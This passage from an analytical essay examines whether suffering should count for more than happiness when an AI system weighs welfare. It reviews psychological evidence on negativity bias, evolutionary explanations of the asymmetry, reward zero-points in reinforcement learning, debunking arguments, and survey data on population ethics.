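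Larger losses do seem to affect people more than equal gains. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study with imaginary stakes of $200 found stronger feelings about losses than about gains. In *Money, well-being, and loss aversion* (2013), Boyce and colleagues followed tens of thousands of people in Germany and the UK and found that a fall in income lowered their reported well-being more than an equal rise increased it. The diminishing value of extra money did not explain the difference. In *The asymmetric experience of positive and negative economic growth* (2015), Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, who also worked on the £12 experiment, and a different group of colleagues found that well-being was more than twice as sensitive to economic contraction as to growth.

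These studies cover events that matter far more than a coin toss, and they are evidence against the view that loss aversion is only a mistake in prediction. But they don't show that people feel losses more intensely in every sense. A recession also brings layoffs and fear of layoffs, so a 1% contraction may be a bigger event in people's lives than 1% of growth. Expectations could explain part of the income result. If someone expects a 2% raise, a 5% raise is 3 points better than she expected and a 5% cut is 7 points worse. Even if she reacts equally to good and bad surprises of the same size, the cut will appear to have 2.3 times the effect of the raise.

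All these comparisons also depend on the rating scale. Most scales run from something like "extremely unhappy" to "extremely happy", with neutral in the middle. If extreme unhappiness is five times as far from neutral as extreme happiness, equal distances on the two sides of the scale represent very unequal feelings. Charpentier and colleagues repeated their experiment with a single scale that ran in one direction for both gains and losses, and the feelings were still symmetrical. The scale is therefore less likely to explain their result, but the problem remains for feelings much stronger than those a £12 bet can cause.

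### Extreme pain and extreme pleasure

People's equally strong reactions to winning and losing small bets don't show how a kidney stone compares with the happiest hour of someone's life. Researchers can't ethically inflict the worst pains, and few could produce the greatest pleasures in a study, so they mostly have to rely on people's memories.

In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, asked people to rank and compare their most intense experiences. He argued that both pleasure and pain have long tails, meaning that the most extreme examples are many times stronger than the merely strong ones. But people compared pleasures with other pleasures and pains with other pains, so even if both tails are long, the survey does not show which is longer.

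Surveys that ask directly how many hours of bliss would make up for an hour of agony can't separate intensity from w, because the answers combine how intense people think each experience is with how much they think suffering matters.

The impact bias is a poor reason to discount people's fear of severe pain, because people can also underestimate strong bodily states. Wilson and Gilbert describe people with heroin addictions who, just after injecting the drug, underestimated how much they would crave it later. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Someone who is comfortable now may underestimate agony in the same way, while overestimating how much she will mind losing $5.

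A phone survey would probably miss both agony and bliss, since they are rare and people in the middle of them are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. These missing moments could determine whether bad experiences outweigh good ones. If agony were 1,000 times as intense as an ordinary bad moment, it would need to last only a thousandth as long as all the ordinary bad moments combined to add as much suffering. The same is true of bliss and ordinary good moments. We can therefore be fairly confident that most people's ordinary hours are more good than bad, but much less confident about the total across a population that includes people in extreme pain.

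### How long feelings last

Bad feelings about past events seem to fade faster than good ones, a pattern psychologists call the fading affect bias. Ritchie and colleagues (2009) asked people how they had felt about events at the time and how they felt about them now. The feeling had faded for 51% of the bad events and 37% of the good ones, and had stayed as strong for 38% of the bad and 39% of the good. Much of this research took place in the United States, but a later project found the same pattern in ten samples with varied ethnic and cultural backgrounds. The bias is weaker or absent in people with depressive symptoms, whose feelings about bad events fade more slowly.

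The fading affect bias concerns the feeling that a memory brings back, not how long the original feeling lasted. A month of grief still lasted a month, even if remembering it hurts less ten years later. The bias also gives some reason to doubt people's reports, looking back, that their lives have been mostly good.

Baumeister and colleagues held that the lasting effects of trauma are evidence that bad is stronger than good. A single terrible event can harm someone for decades, and they could think of no good event with comparable power. Corns replies that revelations and epiphanies seem to be candidates, and that psychologists may have studied them less. She adds that if trauma has no opposite, it is hard to see how it could be an example of bad outweighing *equal* good. That second point is a fair criticism of the general principle. But for someone adding up the good and bad in a life, an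 unusually harmful event with no good equivalent is still a reason to expect more bad.

People also disagree about whether a pain matters less if they forget it. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (2025) reports an experiment in which 89 people compared a treatment involving an hour of pain they would remember with one involving ten hours of pain they would never remember. Of these people, 47% preferred the single hour, 33% preferred the ten hours and 20% were indifferent. A system that minimises hours of pain and one that minimises painful memories would recommend different treatments, and either recommendation would go against the wishes of many patients.

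### Learning from good and bad surprises

Bad events could also matter more because people learn more from them. Researchers usually test this with a simple model in which a person keeps an estimate, V, of what an option is worth and adjusts it after each payment r:

new V = old V + α(r − old V).

The surprise is the difference between the payment and her estimate. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the surprise that she adds to her estimate. If good and bad surprises have separate learning rates, we can compare the rates to see which kind she learns from more.

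Studies conflict on whether learning rates are higher for good surprises or bad ones. Lefebvre and colleagues found higher rates for good surprises (*Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, 2017), while Samuel Gershman mostly found higher rates for bad ones (*Do learning rates adapt to the distribution of rewards?*, 2015).

If an option pays $1 half the time and nothing otherwise, its true average is 50 cents. Someone with a learning rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones will come to estimate it at around 75 cents, while someone with the opposite rates will estimate it at around 25 cents. The second person will avoid the option because she has learned the wrong average, even if she doesn't dislike losses. An assistant that watched only her choices could easily mistake this for loss aversion.

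One possible source of conflict is the researcher's assumption about what people expected at the start. Suppose someone initially expects 50 cents from each of two such options and changes her estimate by 20% of any surprise, a learning rate of 0.2. If the first option pays $1, her estimate for it rises by 10 cents. If it pays nothing, her estimate falls by 10 cents. A researcher who assumes she started at zero will treat the $1 payment as a surprise of a full dollar, so the 10-cent rise will look like a learning rate of only 0.1. The researcher will also see no surprise when the option pays nothing, even though her estimate fell. This error makes her seem less responsive to good news than she is. Assuming she started at $1 would make her seem less responsive to bad news than she is.

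The strength of an experience depends on its rarity as well as on expectation. In evaluative conditioning, a neutral image such as a triangle appears repeatedly with a pleasant or unpleasant picture, and people come to like or dislike the triangle. Experiments that use equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pictures do not find the stronger effect for unpleasant ones that a negativity bias should produce. Sperlich and Unkelbach (2025) set out to explain why. According to In-Mind's *Negativity Bias*, they showed one group four shapes paired with pleasant pictures and one with an unpleasant picture, and showed another group the reverse. In both groups, the single rare pairing had the stronger effect.

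Most people feel bad less often than they feel good, so this result helps explain how bad events can have more impact without being more intense. It also predicts that the asymmetry will shrink or reverse for someone having a terrible year. An assistant that learned its user's reactions during good times might give too little weight to a small piece of good news in a bad year.

### Whether bad is stronger in general

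Corns argues that psychologists should give up the general principle that bad is stronger than good, partly because it does not specify which sense of "bad" or "good" counts. An experience can be bad in one way and good in another, like detailed criticism from a colleague, which is unpleasant to read but useful. Researchers also need a measure of an event's size that is separate from the effects they are testing. Without one, when an insult has more effect than a compliment, they cannot tell whether bad is stronger or the insult was simply the bigger event.

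Corns also objects that psychologists treat events and feelings as interchangeable. Neutral social contact seems to satisfy people's need to belong about as well as positive contact, while negative contact clearly does not, and Baumeister and colleagues took this as support for the principle that bad is stronger than good. Corns points out that a neighbour hanging out the washing may be a neutral event and still give someone a pleasant sense of belonging, so counting the event as neutral hides a good feeling that helped satisfy that need.

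The rest of her argument offers other explanations for the findings. Learning that an acquaintance is a liar may change someone's opinion more than learning that she is kind because lying is more revealing. The communication researcher Kathy Kellermann had noticed in 1984 that, under this explanation, "brilliant" should sometimes affect an impression more than "clumsy", whereas the negativity bias predicts the opposite. In a marriage, an insult may matter more than a hug because the partner expected the hug. Some results may even come from the task itself. Students who wrote about traumatic experiences had better health afterwards if they used more negative emotion words, but those words suited the subject, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit from using words of grief to describe a holiday.

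The conditioning experiments, conducted years later, give Corns's position some of its best support. They separated badness from rarity, and rarity predicted which pairing had more effect. The findings on first impressions and close relationships are less decisive, because informativeness and expectation could explain them but Corns does not show how much they do. The income studies hold up best against her criticism of the wording because they test a definite claim, comparing how equal monetary gains and losses affect a stated measure of well-being. They do not establish whether unmet expectations explain the result.

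Her conclusion is right about the general principle but may suggest too much about ordinary life. If bad events are usually rarer and more surprising than good ones, they will usually have more effect, whatever the reason. Someone can rely on this pattern to predict how a user will react to a rude message, but not to estimate how much the message hurt the user, because some of the reaction may reflect surprise or what the user learned about the sender.

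Corns proposes replacing the principle with narrower claims that researchers could test one at a time. One is that unpleasant states hold attention more than pleasant ones do. Another is that people remember events better when they judge them bad than when they judge them good. This differs from the claim that people remember *harmful* events better, because a smoker, for example, may judge a cigarette good although it harms her. Existing results differ enough between domains to make a single answer misleading.

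| Domain | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of emotions in daily life | Good more common | Trampe and colleagues: 1.5 to 2.5 times as common, depending on how mixed moments count |
| Moments people would keep or skip | Good more common | Killingsworth, Stewart and Greene: people would skip 40% of their lives |
| Feelings attached to memories | Good lasts longer | Ritchie and colleagues: feelings faded for 51% of bad events and 37% of good ones |
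| Feelings about winning or losing up to £12 | No difference | Charpentier and colleagues |
| Learning to like or dislike a shape | No difference with equal numbers; otherwise the rarer kind is stronger | Sperlich and Unkelbach |
| Learning from surprising payments | Studies disagree | Lefebvre and colleagues: good stronger; Gershman: bad stronger |
| Predicted feelings about a small bet | Bad stronger | Kermer and colleagues: people expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5 |
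| Well-being after a change in income | Bad stronger | Boyce and colleagues; expectations may explain part of it |
| First impressions of people | Bad often stronger | Kellermann: bad traits may be more informative |
| Extreme pain and extreme pleasure | Unknown | Gómez-Emilsson: long tails for both, with no direct comparison |

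## Why the asymmetry might have evolved, and whether that discredits it

For most animals, the worst thing that can happen in the next minute matters more than the best. A predator can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while one meal or mating adds only a little to them. Evolutionary explanations of why people react so strongly to bad events usually start from this difference.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding considers a possible exception in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022). Someone who gained great power might have far more children than average, so "winning big" could matter more to evolution than dying. Vinding answers that having so many children takes continual effort, while a single death prevents any further children. His answer seems right for single events, and feelings mostly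 respond to those.

### When false alarms are cheap

Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a predator. It loses 1 unit of energy if it flees from nothing, 100 if it stays and there is a predator, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance of a predator, the animal loses an average of 1 × (1 − p) by fleeing and 100 × p by staying. It therefore loses less on average by fleeing whenever p is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

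Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a similar example in which running away costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000. The threshold there is 1/100, because the animal pays for running even when the lion is real. If every noise carries exactly that 1% chance, 99% of the animal's flights will be false alarms, and its behaviour will still be normal. (Clearer signs of a lion would produce a smaller share of false alarms.)

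When the animal flees 100 times from one lion, it uses 10,000 calories, as many as it would lose in the attack it prevents. An observer might think it gives lions too much weight, but it is weighing the harm at exactly its actual size. Its caution is therefore no evidence that harm deserves extra weight.

The user who refused the $6-or-$5 toss might have had a reason of this kind. People who offer strangers favourable bets are sometimes cheating. If there is a probability q that the coin is rigged to make her lose, the toss is worth 0.50 − 5.50q dollars on average, which is negative when q is above 1/11. Someone with a λ of exactly 1 should therefore refuse if she thinks there is a 10% chance of a trick.

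People can act cautiously without a distorted view of the world. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a woman who sees something long, dark and thin on a forest path. She can step carefully while correctly believing that it is probably a stick. If evolution had biased her perception, she would instead overestimate the chance of a snake. In their model, even small differences in the cost of errors had a large effect on choices, while biased perception pushed beliefs in the wrong direction only if the bias was strong. In their experiment, a prompt meant to make people suspect hidden agents had no detectable effect on what people chose.

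Caution isn't always the best policy when one mistake is worse than the other. Efferson and colleagues also describe a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Accepting it is worth about $99 on average, although the person who accepts will nearly always lose. The worse mistake here is missing a gain, so by the same reasoning it is better to be bold.

The right amount of caution also depends on how well an animal can tell danger from safety. In the simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals and small cooperative groups evolved a bias against the worse error, but large cooperative groups did not, because they were accurate enough without one. No bias evolved when the two errors were equally bad. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* shows mathematically that the best degree of bias depends on the difference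 between the severities of the two errors, each multiplied by how often that error can arise, while the best investment in telling danger from safety depends on their sum. An assistant that can check whether the other party has paid out honestly on thousands of earlier tosses needs less of this caution than its user does.

All of this explains how easily an alarm should go off, but not how bad it should feel. Nesse notes that protective responses such as anxiety, cough and fever are often stronger than the situation requires, which is partly why doctors can often relieve them safely. Occasionally they can't. For example, a patient can develop pneumonia after surgery if medication suppresses too much coughing. A system that removed all of its user's excess caution could make the same mistake.

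### Christiano's argument about easy pleasures

In *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks why it seems so much harder to create very good experiences than very bad ones. People get bored, want variety even when they aren't bored, and want their joys to be real and meaningful. Nothing similar seems to make misery hard to create.

Christiano accepts two common explanations, that the worst sudden events in nature are worse than the best ones are good, and that it is easier to injure an animal than to help it. He adds a third, which concerns mistakes in the rewards given to an agent that learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. If a harmless action gets too low a reward, the agent avoids it, which does little harm unless that action was the only way to achieve something good. If a useless or harmful action gets too high a reward, the agent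 seeks it out repeatedly, so even a very rare mistake of this kind can ruin the agent.

Suppose an animal always eats the berry that tastes best. Ten kinds are good for it, with values from 1 to 10 units, and an eleventh does 100 units of harm. If the 10-unit berry tastes foul, the animal eats the 9-unit berry instead and loses 1 unit per meal. If the harmful berry tastes best, the animal loses 110 units per meal compared with eating the 10-unit berry.

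On Christiano's account, evolution was in the position of the agent's designer. Animals have always looked for easy ways to feel good, and those that found one and stuck to it left fewer descendants, so selection favoured general defences such as boredom and a dislike of empty pleasures. There was no similar pressure to make extreme suffering hard to produce, because animals never looked for ways to feel terrible.

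A commenter on the post extends the argument to the strength of pain. If strong pain and extreme pain lead to the same amount of avoidance, selection does not favor the milder one. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, makes a similar point on the website Reducing Suffering. Burning to death hurts far more than freezing to death. Fire does damage so quickly that intense pain helps keep animals away from it, and there was no benefit in reducing the pain once the burns were bad enough to kill. It is less clear why animals can feel pain that leaves them unable to act. Commenters suggested that there may be no easy way to cap pain without also dulling its milder forms, and that an animal hurt that badly would rarely have survived anyway. Both suggestions are plausible, but the commenters gave no evidence for either.

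Another commenter objected that the main argument can be turned around. An agent that overrates an action will sometimes take it, which does little harm if the action isn't very bad, while an agent that wrongly fears something will avoid it and may miss something wonderful. So if the environment has as many great opportunities as great dangers, the two mistakes should be equally bad.

An agent trying to get the most reward picks an overrated action every time, however rare such actions are. When it underrates an action, it loses only the difference between that action and the next best. The asymmetry comes from always choosing whatever scores highest, so it would exist even in a symmetric environment.

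Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this. Let V(x) be the true value of an option x and E(x) the score the agent gives it. The agent picks the option with the highest score, and its loss compared with picking the truly best option is at most

min over x of {[V(best) − V(x)] + [V(x) − E(x)]} + max over x of [E(x) − V(x)].

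The first part is small as long as at least one good option gets a fair score, but the second is small only if the agent doesn't greatly overrate *any* option. If the best berry scores 0 because of its foul taste, the formula gives a maximum loss of 1. If the harmful berry scores 20 and the others have accurate scores, the maximum loss is 110.

The objection still has some force where good options are scarce. If the best berry were worth 1,000 units and the next best 9, an animal that avoided the best one because it tasted foul would lose 991 units per meal. Experience can also reverse the asymmetry when the mistake is in what an animal expects rather than in the reward. An animal that expects too much of a berry will try it and learn its mistake, but one that expects too little may never try it. Christiano's argument avoids this problem because it is about the reward, and a harmful berry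 that tastes wonderful will taste wonderful every time.

The argument gives good reason to think that evolution made lasting, effortless bliss hard to reach. It gives much less reason to think that ordinary bad moments are more intense than ordinary good ones, and evidence from daily life doesn't show that they are. Christiano concludes, optimistically, that our intuitions about pleasure and pain may be a poor guide to a world in which people can get around evolution's constraints, so creating very good lives may be difficult but not impossible. He thinks it possible but unlikely that evolution set a limit on pleasure that nobody can overcome.

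### Where bad begins

All of these arguments treat some rewards as good and others as bad. For a simple learning agent, that line can be arbitrary. Tomasik gives a short proof in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). Suppose an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, T, and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the total to

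(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + Tc.

The extra Tc is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change the best course of action. An agent choosing between rewards of −3 and −1 behaves like one choosing between 7 and 9. It would be odd if the first suffered and the second were happy merely because a programmer had added 10.

The computer scientist Len Schubert, whom Tomasik quotes, imagines changing the numbers this way in an injured robot. If the robot still calls for help and protects its leg exactly as before, the change doesn't seem to have removed its pain. A designer also can't simply replace the pain with a reward for tending injuries, because the robot would then injure itself to get the reward.

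The proof depends on the fixed number of steps. If an agent can stop early and get nothing more, ten steps at −1 each are worse than stopping at once. If 2 is added to each reward, the ten steps earn +1 each and are better than stopping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same exception for tasks that end when the agent reaches certain states. Adding a constant can also affect how an agent learns. In a small grid-world task in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), lowering every reward made the agent find good behaviour much faster, although the best behaviour did not change.

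One could use the first exception to define the zero point by calling an experience bad if the agent would rather have nothing than have it. Tomasik doubts this, since people who knew exactly when they would die would still feel the difference between pleasure and pain. He finds it more plausible that a bad experience is one an agent tries to escape and to have less often in future, but admits that seeking one thing is often the same as avoiding another. We could describe a machine that balances a pole as seeking an upright pole or as avoiding a fallen one.

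In animals, the line between pleasure and pain may come from having separate brain systems for reward and punishment. Tomasik draws on a suggestion by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that feelings use energy. A brain with a single system would have to keep its neurons firing at a moderate rate so that the rate could drop when something bad happened. With two systems, both can stay fairly quiet until something unusual happens. If that is right, the difference between pleasure and pain is real in people but an accident of how their brains work, and other minds might not share it.

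This matters for a system that learns values from choices, because the standard choice model recovers only differences in reward, and applying the suffering weight, w, also requires knowing where zero is. Suppose one policy leaves two people at +4 and −2, and another leaves them at +1 and 0. If w is 1, the first policy scores 2 and the second scores 1. If w is 2, the −2 counts as −4, so the first policy scores 0 and the second still scores 1. Adding 2 to every number changes none of the choices these people would make for themselves, but the policies now leave them at +6 and 0, and at +3 and +2. Nobody is below zero, so the first policy scores higher, by 6 to 5, whatever the value of w.

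So a designer who uses any w other than 1 has to decide where suffering starts, which can't be determined from a record of choices like the user's bets. Symmetry doesn't entirely remove the problem. Tomasik points out that classical utilitarians, who give pleasure and pain equal weight, also need a zero point to say whether adding another life to the world makes things better.

### More intense, or overrated?

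Evolution could have made suffering more intense than happiness, or made people overrate suffering compared with happiness of the same intensity. A system should respect a difference in intensity as a fact about welfare and correct overrating as an error. On the unequal-costs account, evolution may have done neither and only made people quicker to avoid danger.

If suffering is more intense than pleasure, that alone is not a reason to raise w. Suppose the pain of a burn is ten times as intense as the pleasure of a meal and lasts just as long. A system with a w of 1 already counts the burn ten times as much as the meal. If its designers also set w at 10 because of the burn's intensity, the system will count the burn 100 times as much.

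The usual argument that people overrate suffering comes from Carl Shulman's short 2012 essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. Shulman accepts that a deadly injury may hurt more than an orgasm pleases, because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once. But he sees no reason why much more intense pleasures should be impossible, especially in artificial minds. People have felt terrible pain or can easily imagine it, but they have felt nothing as good as that pain is bad, so their intuitions may be skewed. He suggests that someone who had experienced both extremes would give less priority to suffering.

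Shulman expects by default that the best possible hardware would produce as much pleasure per unit of energy as pain. Knutsson (2017) replies that even if the two were equally efficient, pain could reach much higher peaks, because the hardware that produced the most pleasure might produce a vast amount of mild pleasure. He also objects that nobody would know how to test whether a joule of energy can produce more fear than pride, because neither has a defined unit, and he thinks pleasure and pain face the same difficulty. This is a serious problem for the claim of equal efficiency, but Shulman's point about skewed intuitions depends only on the weaker claim that far greater pleasures are possible.

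### Debunking arguments

Even if people give suffering extra weight because of their evolutionary history, it takes a further argument to show that they are wrong to do so. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the usual argument with an example. Suppose you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to natural selection. They claim that selection shaped some of our values, and that it favours whatever helps animals reproduce, whether or not it is morally correct. They conclude that those values are unjustified.

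The argument casts doubt on the judgement that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness, but it can't make pain itself any less bad. If a pill gives you a headache, learning that the pill caused it doesn't stop your head from hurting. Likewise, the fact that evolution made burns painful is no reason to count the pain for less.

It also matters how many values the argument targets. Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which target particular values such as egoism, retribution or favouring our own species, from global ones, which target all moral values at once. On the most ambitious global arguments, our values are hopelessly mistaken and we can't even guess at better ones, so there would be nothing to align an AI system with. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what we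 believe. A global argument also wouldn't help set w, because it would undermine the beliefs that suffering is bad and that happiness is good, along with any belief about how to compare them.

Only a local argument could favour a lower w. It would have to show that evolution distorted our comparison of bad and good but left the rest of our values mostly intact. Dale and Saad allow for such corrections, and mention that debunking arguments may change the relative weights of values we already hold. Whether a system should make the correction depends partly on what its designers want it to follow. If that is the user's preferences, the argument matters only if she would want it taken into account, but if it is the correct moral view, the argument matters whatever she thinks.

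Dale and Saad would rather have AI systems change their values too little in response to these arguments than too much, because a mistaken change could make almost any safe system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They therefore want systems to resist such changes by default but let human overseers correct them, and they suggest giving power to a parliament of differing AIs instead of to any one system. This applies the smoke-detector reasoning to arguments. It is a good reason to keep a deployed assistant from reasoning its way to abandoning its user's values, but it isn't evidence that those values are right. Designers choosing a w before training still have to judge the argument on its merits.

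### What suffering-focused writers reply

Vinding's main reply is that discrediting the asymmetry would not establish symmetry. Even if the best pleasure and the worst pain were equally intense, someone would still have to show that the pleasure can make up for the pain, and Vinding thinks there are independent moral reasons to deny this. He also questions whether pleasures are the positive counterpart of pains. People might seek food and company to relieve a felt need, in which case the best possible state would be complete contentment.

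This reply is logically right, because removing the support for a w of 10 doesn't justify a w of 1. But it helps only people whose reasons for a high w don't depend on the intuition under suspicion, and some of the moral reasons Vinding gives appeal to the reader's reaction to cases of torture.

Vinding also disputes that our limited experience is a reason to favour symmetry. Most people have never felt the greatest possible pleasure, but they haven't felt the worst possible suffering either. Some who have known unusually intense bliss, such as the meditator Roger Thisdell, still deny that pleasure is a positive good. These few reports show that great pleasure doesn't persuade everyone, but we can't infer from them what most people would think, because people who meditate a great deal and write about suffering aren't a random sample.

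Tomasik concedes most of the debunking argument. In Reducing Suffering's *Is my suffering focus a bias*, he says that his strongest reason for putting suffering first is his horror at extreme pain, which plausibly comes from how human brains happen to work. He suspects that a painful illness in his teens contributed. But evolution also explains why people want novelty and variety, and few of them conclude from this that a good future could consist of one blissful moment repeated forever. Evolution explains why people care about happiness, too. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a value, someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally would have to give up both.

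Tomasik applies this to Shulman's suggestion about experiencing both extremes. Part of being extremely happy is badly wanting the experience to continue, so it would probably change Tomasik's values as well as inform him. He compares the experience to a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people, which Gandhi would have good reason to refuse.

The comparison with novelty shows that an evolutionary origin doesn't discredit the asymmetry by itself. A debunker also needs to explain why this particular origin is misleading. Shulman at least gives a specific explanation, that people have sampled pain far more widely than pleasure. Tomasik's reply is less convincing because the same argument applies equally to suffering. If great happiness would distort someone's values, great suffering may already have done so. His position is coherent for a person deciding which of his own values to keep,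 but it gives a designer no reason to build those values into an assistant for users who don't share them.

Vinding's last reply is that evolution may also have biased people in the other direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that humans have an "existence bias", a drive to go on living almost no matter what. This drive would make people reluctant to accept that the suffering in a life could outweigh its joys, and so could make symmetry seem more attractive than it should. Vinding suggests that this bias may be stronger than any bias against symmetry, but nobody has measured either one. Two opposing biases of unknown size are a reason to be less certain about w, but not a reason to favour any particular value, including 1.

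## Deciding whether suffering counts for more than happiness

Suppose the assistant can pay either to end a stranger's toothache an hour sooner or to give the stranger an extra hour at a concert, and that the toothache is exactly as intense as the concert is enjoyable. If w, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, is 1, the two options are worth the same. If w is 2, the concert is the better choice only if it lasts more than two extra hours. Evolutionary explanations of the human asymmetry don't settle which weight is right, so a designer has to look at the arguments about value. Those arguments depend on what it means for a pain to be exactly as intense as a pleasure, and some philosophers doubt that this comparison is meaningful.

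### What equal intensity means

According to Knutsson, w makes sense only if happiness and suffering lie on a single scale with a true zero, so that one experience can be twice as strong as another. The sizes of these experiences must also be facts that someone could assess without first judging how good or bad they are. To use w for more than one person, a designer would also have to compare feelings between people.

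It is hard to measure happiness and suffering without making value judgements. The philosopher James Griffin suggested in 1979 that, in many cases, judging some happiness to be just greater than some unhappiness may simply be preferring to have both rather than neither. If so, w has nothing left to measure. Knutsson largely accepts this. On his account, two people who seem to disagree about w may instead disagree about how much suffering there is. For example, one might rate a toothache at 4 and count it double, while the other rates it at 8 and counts it once, and both would pay the same to end it. Knutsson adds that people who favour equal weights have the same problem, since they also need to know which amounts are equal.

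The most direct way to find a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity is to ask people to match them. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard explains that some psychologists think people can match the loudness of a sound to the sweetness of a taste, and that the same method might work for pleasure and pain. He tried something similar on himself, imagining 30 minutes in a warm bath and 30 minutes of being cold. He could not say with confidence whether adding both to his life would make it better or worse. He also suspected that his sense of their intensity already reflected his view of their value.

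Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, is more confident. Using an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, he points out that we can all compare the pain of torture with the pleasure of a jelly bean, apparently without comparing their worth. He thinks we could draw up a rough list of matching pairs, perhaps a morning coffee and a dose of cough syrup. Such examples make it hard to deny that these comparisons are meaningful. But to tell a w of 1 from a w of 2, a designer has to match intensities to well within a factor of two, and nobody has shown that people can do that.

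Hurka also suggests that a pain and a pleasure of comparable intensity take up similar amounts of attention, which researchers could measure in a laboratory. But bad things may hold attention better than good things of the same felt strength. Suppose a pain of strength 5 is as absorbing as a pleasure of strength 8. Someone whose true w is 1.6 would find the two equally important, so a researcher who had matched them by attention would report a w of 1.

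Another proposal, which goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, measures pleasure and displeasure by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. A pain ten steps below neutral then counts as equal in size to a pleasure ten steps above it. This works only if the steps are the same size on both sides. If people make finer distinctions among bad experiences than among good ones, as Rozin and Royzman's idea of negative differentiation suggests, counting steps will overstate the size of pains relative to pleasures.

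The alternative is to define equal amounts by what someone would exchange. Suppose the user would accept an hour of toothache for three hours at a concert, but no less. By this definition, the hour of toothache contains as much suffering as the three hours of concert contain happiness, so w is 1 for her own trade-offs whatever she prefers. We can't tell from her exchange rate how far it reflects intensity and how far importance, and the same is true of surveys in which people trade bliss against agony. A designer who then applied a w of 3 would count one hour of toothache as nine hours of concert.

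The exchange rate someone gives between suffering and happiness also depends on how they feel at the time. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, points out that a person in agony might give up all future pleasure to make it stop, while a person in extreme bliss might accept any amount of future suffering to make it continue. The same person might refuse both trades when calm. He sees no impartial moment from which to choose between these answers.

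Measuring suffering and happiness by exchange therefore gives precise numbers, but it settles by definition whether suffering counts for more. Measuring them by felt intensity leaves that question open, though hard to answer precisely, so w refers to felt intensity here.

Even then, the extra weight could come from two sources, which Woodard distinguishes. A pain might lower a person's own welfare more than an equally intense pleasure raises it, or a unit of lost welfare might count for more *morally* than a unit gained. The two effects would multiply, so if the toothache is twice as bad for the stranger as the concert is good, and harms count morally 1.5 times as much as benefits, w is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

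### What people say when asked

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel something like falling in love while the rest always feel something like being tortured. On average, participants said 75.6% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed. Other participants imagined a world in which everyone alternated between the two states, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75.0% of the time. The two answers did not differ significantly in this study of 474 people, so it seemed to matter little whether the happiness went to the people who suffered or to others.

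To turn such an answer into a weight, let h be the share of happy people at which the world is just worth having. If each happy person counts 1 and each unhappy person counts w, the two sides balance when

h = w(1 − h), so w = h / (1 − h).

An answer of 75% gives a w of 3. But Caviola and colleagues warn that participants may have thought torture was more intense than falling in love. If so, even someone who gives equally intense suffering and happiness the same weight would ask for more than 50%.

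Their next study, with 356 people, tried to deal with this by adding a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with −1 and +1 standing for very mild unhappiness and happiness. Different groups considered different combinations. The last column of the table shows the w that each average answer implies if participants took the numbers on the scale literally.

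| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82.0% | 0.05 |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 61.9% | about 160 |

The last two rows make it doubtful that the first two show a modest priority for suffering that grows with its intensity. Someone with a w of 1 who took the scale literally would want about 99% of people to be happy when mild happiness has to make up for extreme suffering, and only about 1% when extreme happiness has to make up for mild suffering. The average answers were 82% and 62%. Participants evidently noticed the difference between mild and extreme, but they didn't treat extreme as 100 times as intense as mild.

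The figures of 2.6 and 1.8 are rough because they come from average percentages. If one person says 50% and another says 94%, their individual weights are 1 and about 16, but their average answer of 72% converts to 2.6. Answers in this study varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points when both states were extreme. The difference between the extreme and mild conditions was also no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

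The wording may have pushed the answers up. Stijn Bruers, one of two experts The Unjournal commissioned to evaluate the paper publicly, suggests also asking what percentages would make the world overall *negative*, according to David Reinstein's summary. If people said that 72% would have to be unhappy, their views would be symmetrical, because they would want a clear majority before calling a world either good or bad. This would also explain why participants in the paper's later experiments judged adding a happy person to be about as good as adding an equally unhappy person was bad.

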